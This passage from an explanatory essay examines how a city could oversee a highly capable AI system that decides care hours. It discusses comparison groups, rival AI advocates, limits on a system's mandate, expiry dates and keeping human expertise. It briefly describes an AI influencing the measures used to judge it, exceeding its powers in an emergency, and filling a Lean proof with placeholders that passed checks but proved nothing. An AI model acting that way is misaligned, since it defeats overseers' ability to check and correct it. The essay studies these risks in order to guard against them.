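Rost warns that a very capable system may change so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and that it may anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it. The city could reduce both problems by keeping a randomly chosen comparison group and letting an independent body choose the measures after the decisions. But he also doubts that overseers could always tell whether the measures reflect what people care about. Hospital admissions, for example, would not show that residents had become lonely.

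Outcomes also become visible only after some people have suffered them, and a one-off decision, such as whether to build a flood barrier, has no comparison group.

### Rival systems as advocates

The woman could also have an AI advocate of her own. It could read the city's records in seconds, find the error about her son and draft the appeal, which would be a great help to someone who can't afford a lawyer.

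Danaher has three doubts about such assistants. Large organisations have far more data than individuals, most people would have to trust whoever built their assistant, and people may defer to the assistant without understanding any more than before. He notes that in human–computer chess teams, top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often.

The city could address the first doubt by giving the advocate access to the data behind the decision. The second is harder to address, because an advocate built on the same model as the city's system might miss the same mistakes. Goldman's point about copied opinions applies here, so residents would benefit from being able to choose among advocates from independent developers. The third doubt matters less when the advocate finds something people can check, such as the son's new address. If the two systems disagree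 about an attribute that no human can grasp, even a debate between them would leave the appeal judge with the same problem as a novice with two experts.

### Limits on scope

People could also limit what a system may decide. The city might let it propose changes of up to two hours a week and require a social worker to approve anything larger. An overseer can enforce this rule without understanding the system, because checking whether a change exceeds two hours takes only subtraction.

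The hard part is keeping the limit in place. Rost describes three ways in which a superintelligence's mandate could grow:

- Legislators see how well it performs and vote to give it more work.
- It exceeds its powers in an emergency, and people approve this afterwards because it helped.
- Its task has vague boundaries, so it keeps finding related problems to solve.

In the first case, every step could be democratic and people could still end up deciding very little.

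A weak limit may look effective when it isn't. National parliaments in the EU can object that a proposed law should be left to individual countries. If enough of them do, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it can still keep it. Twelve parliaments objected in 2012 to a proposal about the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew it. But Rost notes that the Commission attributed the withdrawal to a lack of support among governments and did not accept the parliaments' objections.

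An expiry date is stronger, since the system loses its authority unless people act to renew it. Roman dictators had a six-month limit, and Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days in 458 BC. However, Rome could function without him. A modern city that dismissed all its social workers while the system set care hours would have little choice but to renew the system's mandate.

### Keeping human expertise alive

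This is one reason to preserve human skills even after machines surpass them. In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) argues for preserving mathematical skills, comparing mathematics to infrastructure that people notice only when it fails. An automated water plant still needs engineers who understand water chemistry, because something will eventually go wrong in a way its designers did not foresee.

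Park's best examples show that people need expertise even to use automatic checks. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. When another AI system tried to write the disproof in Lean, Lean's library lacked some of the mathematics it needed, and the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the software's checks but proved nothing. Somebody had to know the subject well enough to recognise this. Park also describes a small neural network that had learned to do a kind of addition by turning numbers into rotations around a circle. Researchers could work out what it was doing only because they already knew the relevant mathematics.

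He worries that the United States is losing such people. For example, George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. He recommends stable funding for training, and public institutions that have their own access to models and data so they can examine advanced AI systems. He also wants AI systems to put the claims that matter most to a decision into a form computers can check, though he accepts that a valid proof can start from false premises or answer the wrong question.

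Park's essay is a policy argument about one field in one country, and it doesn't show how many experts would be enough. No amount of training would let human experts explain a concept outside H. Danaher also warns that if only a few specialists can review a system, citizens may just exchange rule by algorithms for rule by experts. Rule by experts would still be better in one respect, because other people can train in the same field and check the experts' work.

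Skills also need practice, which funding alone doesn't provide. The city could have social workers assess a randomly chosen tenth of residents without seeing the system's answer. This would keep the social workers competent, give the city a standard of comparison, and make it possible to switch the system off. It would also cost more, and if the system was better than the social workers, those residents would get worse decisions.
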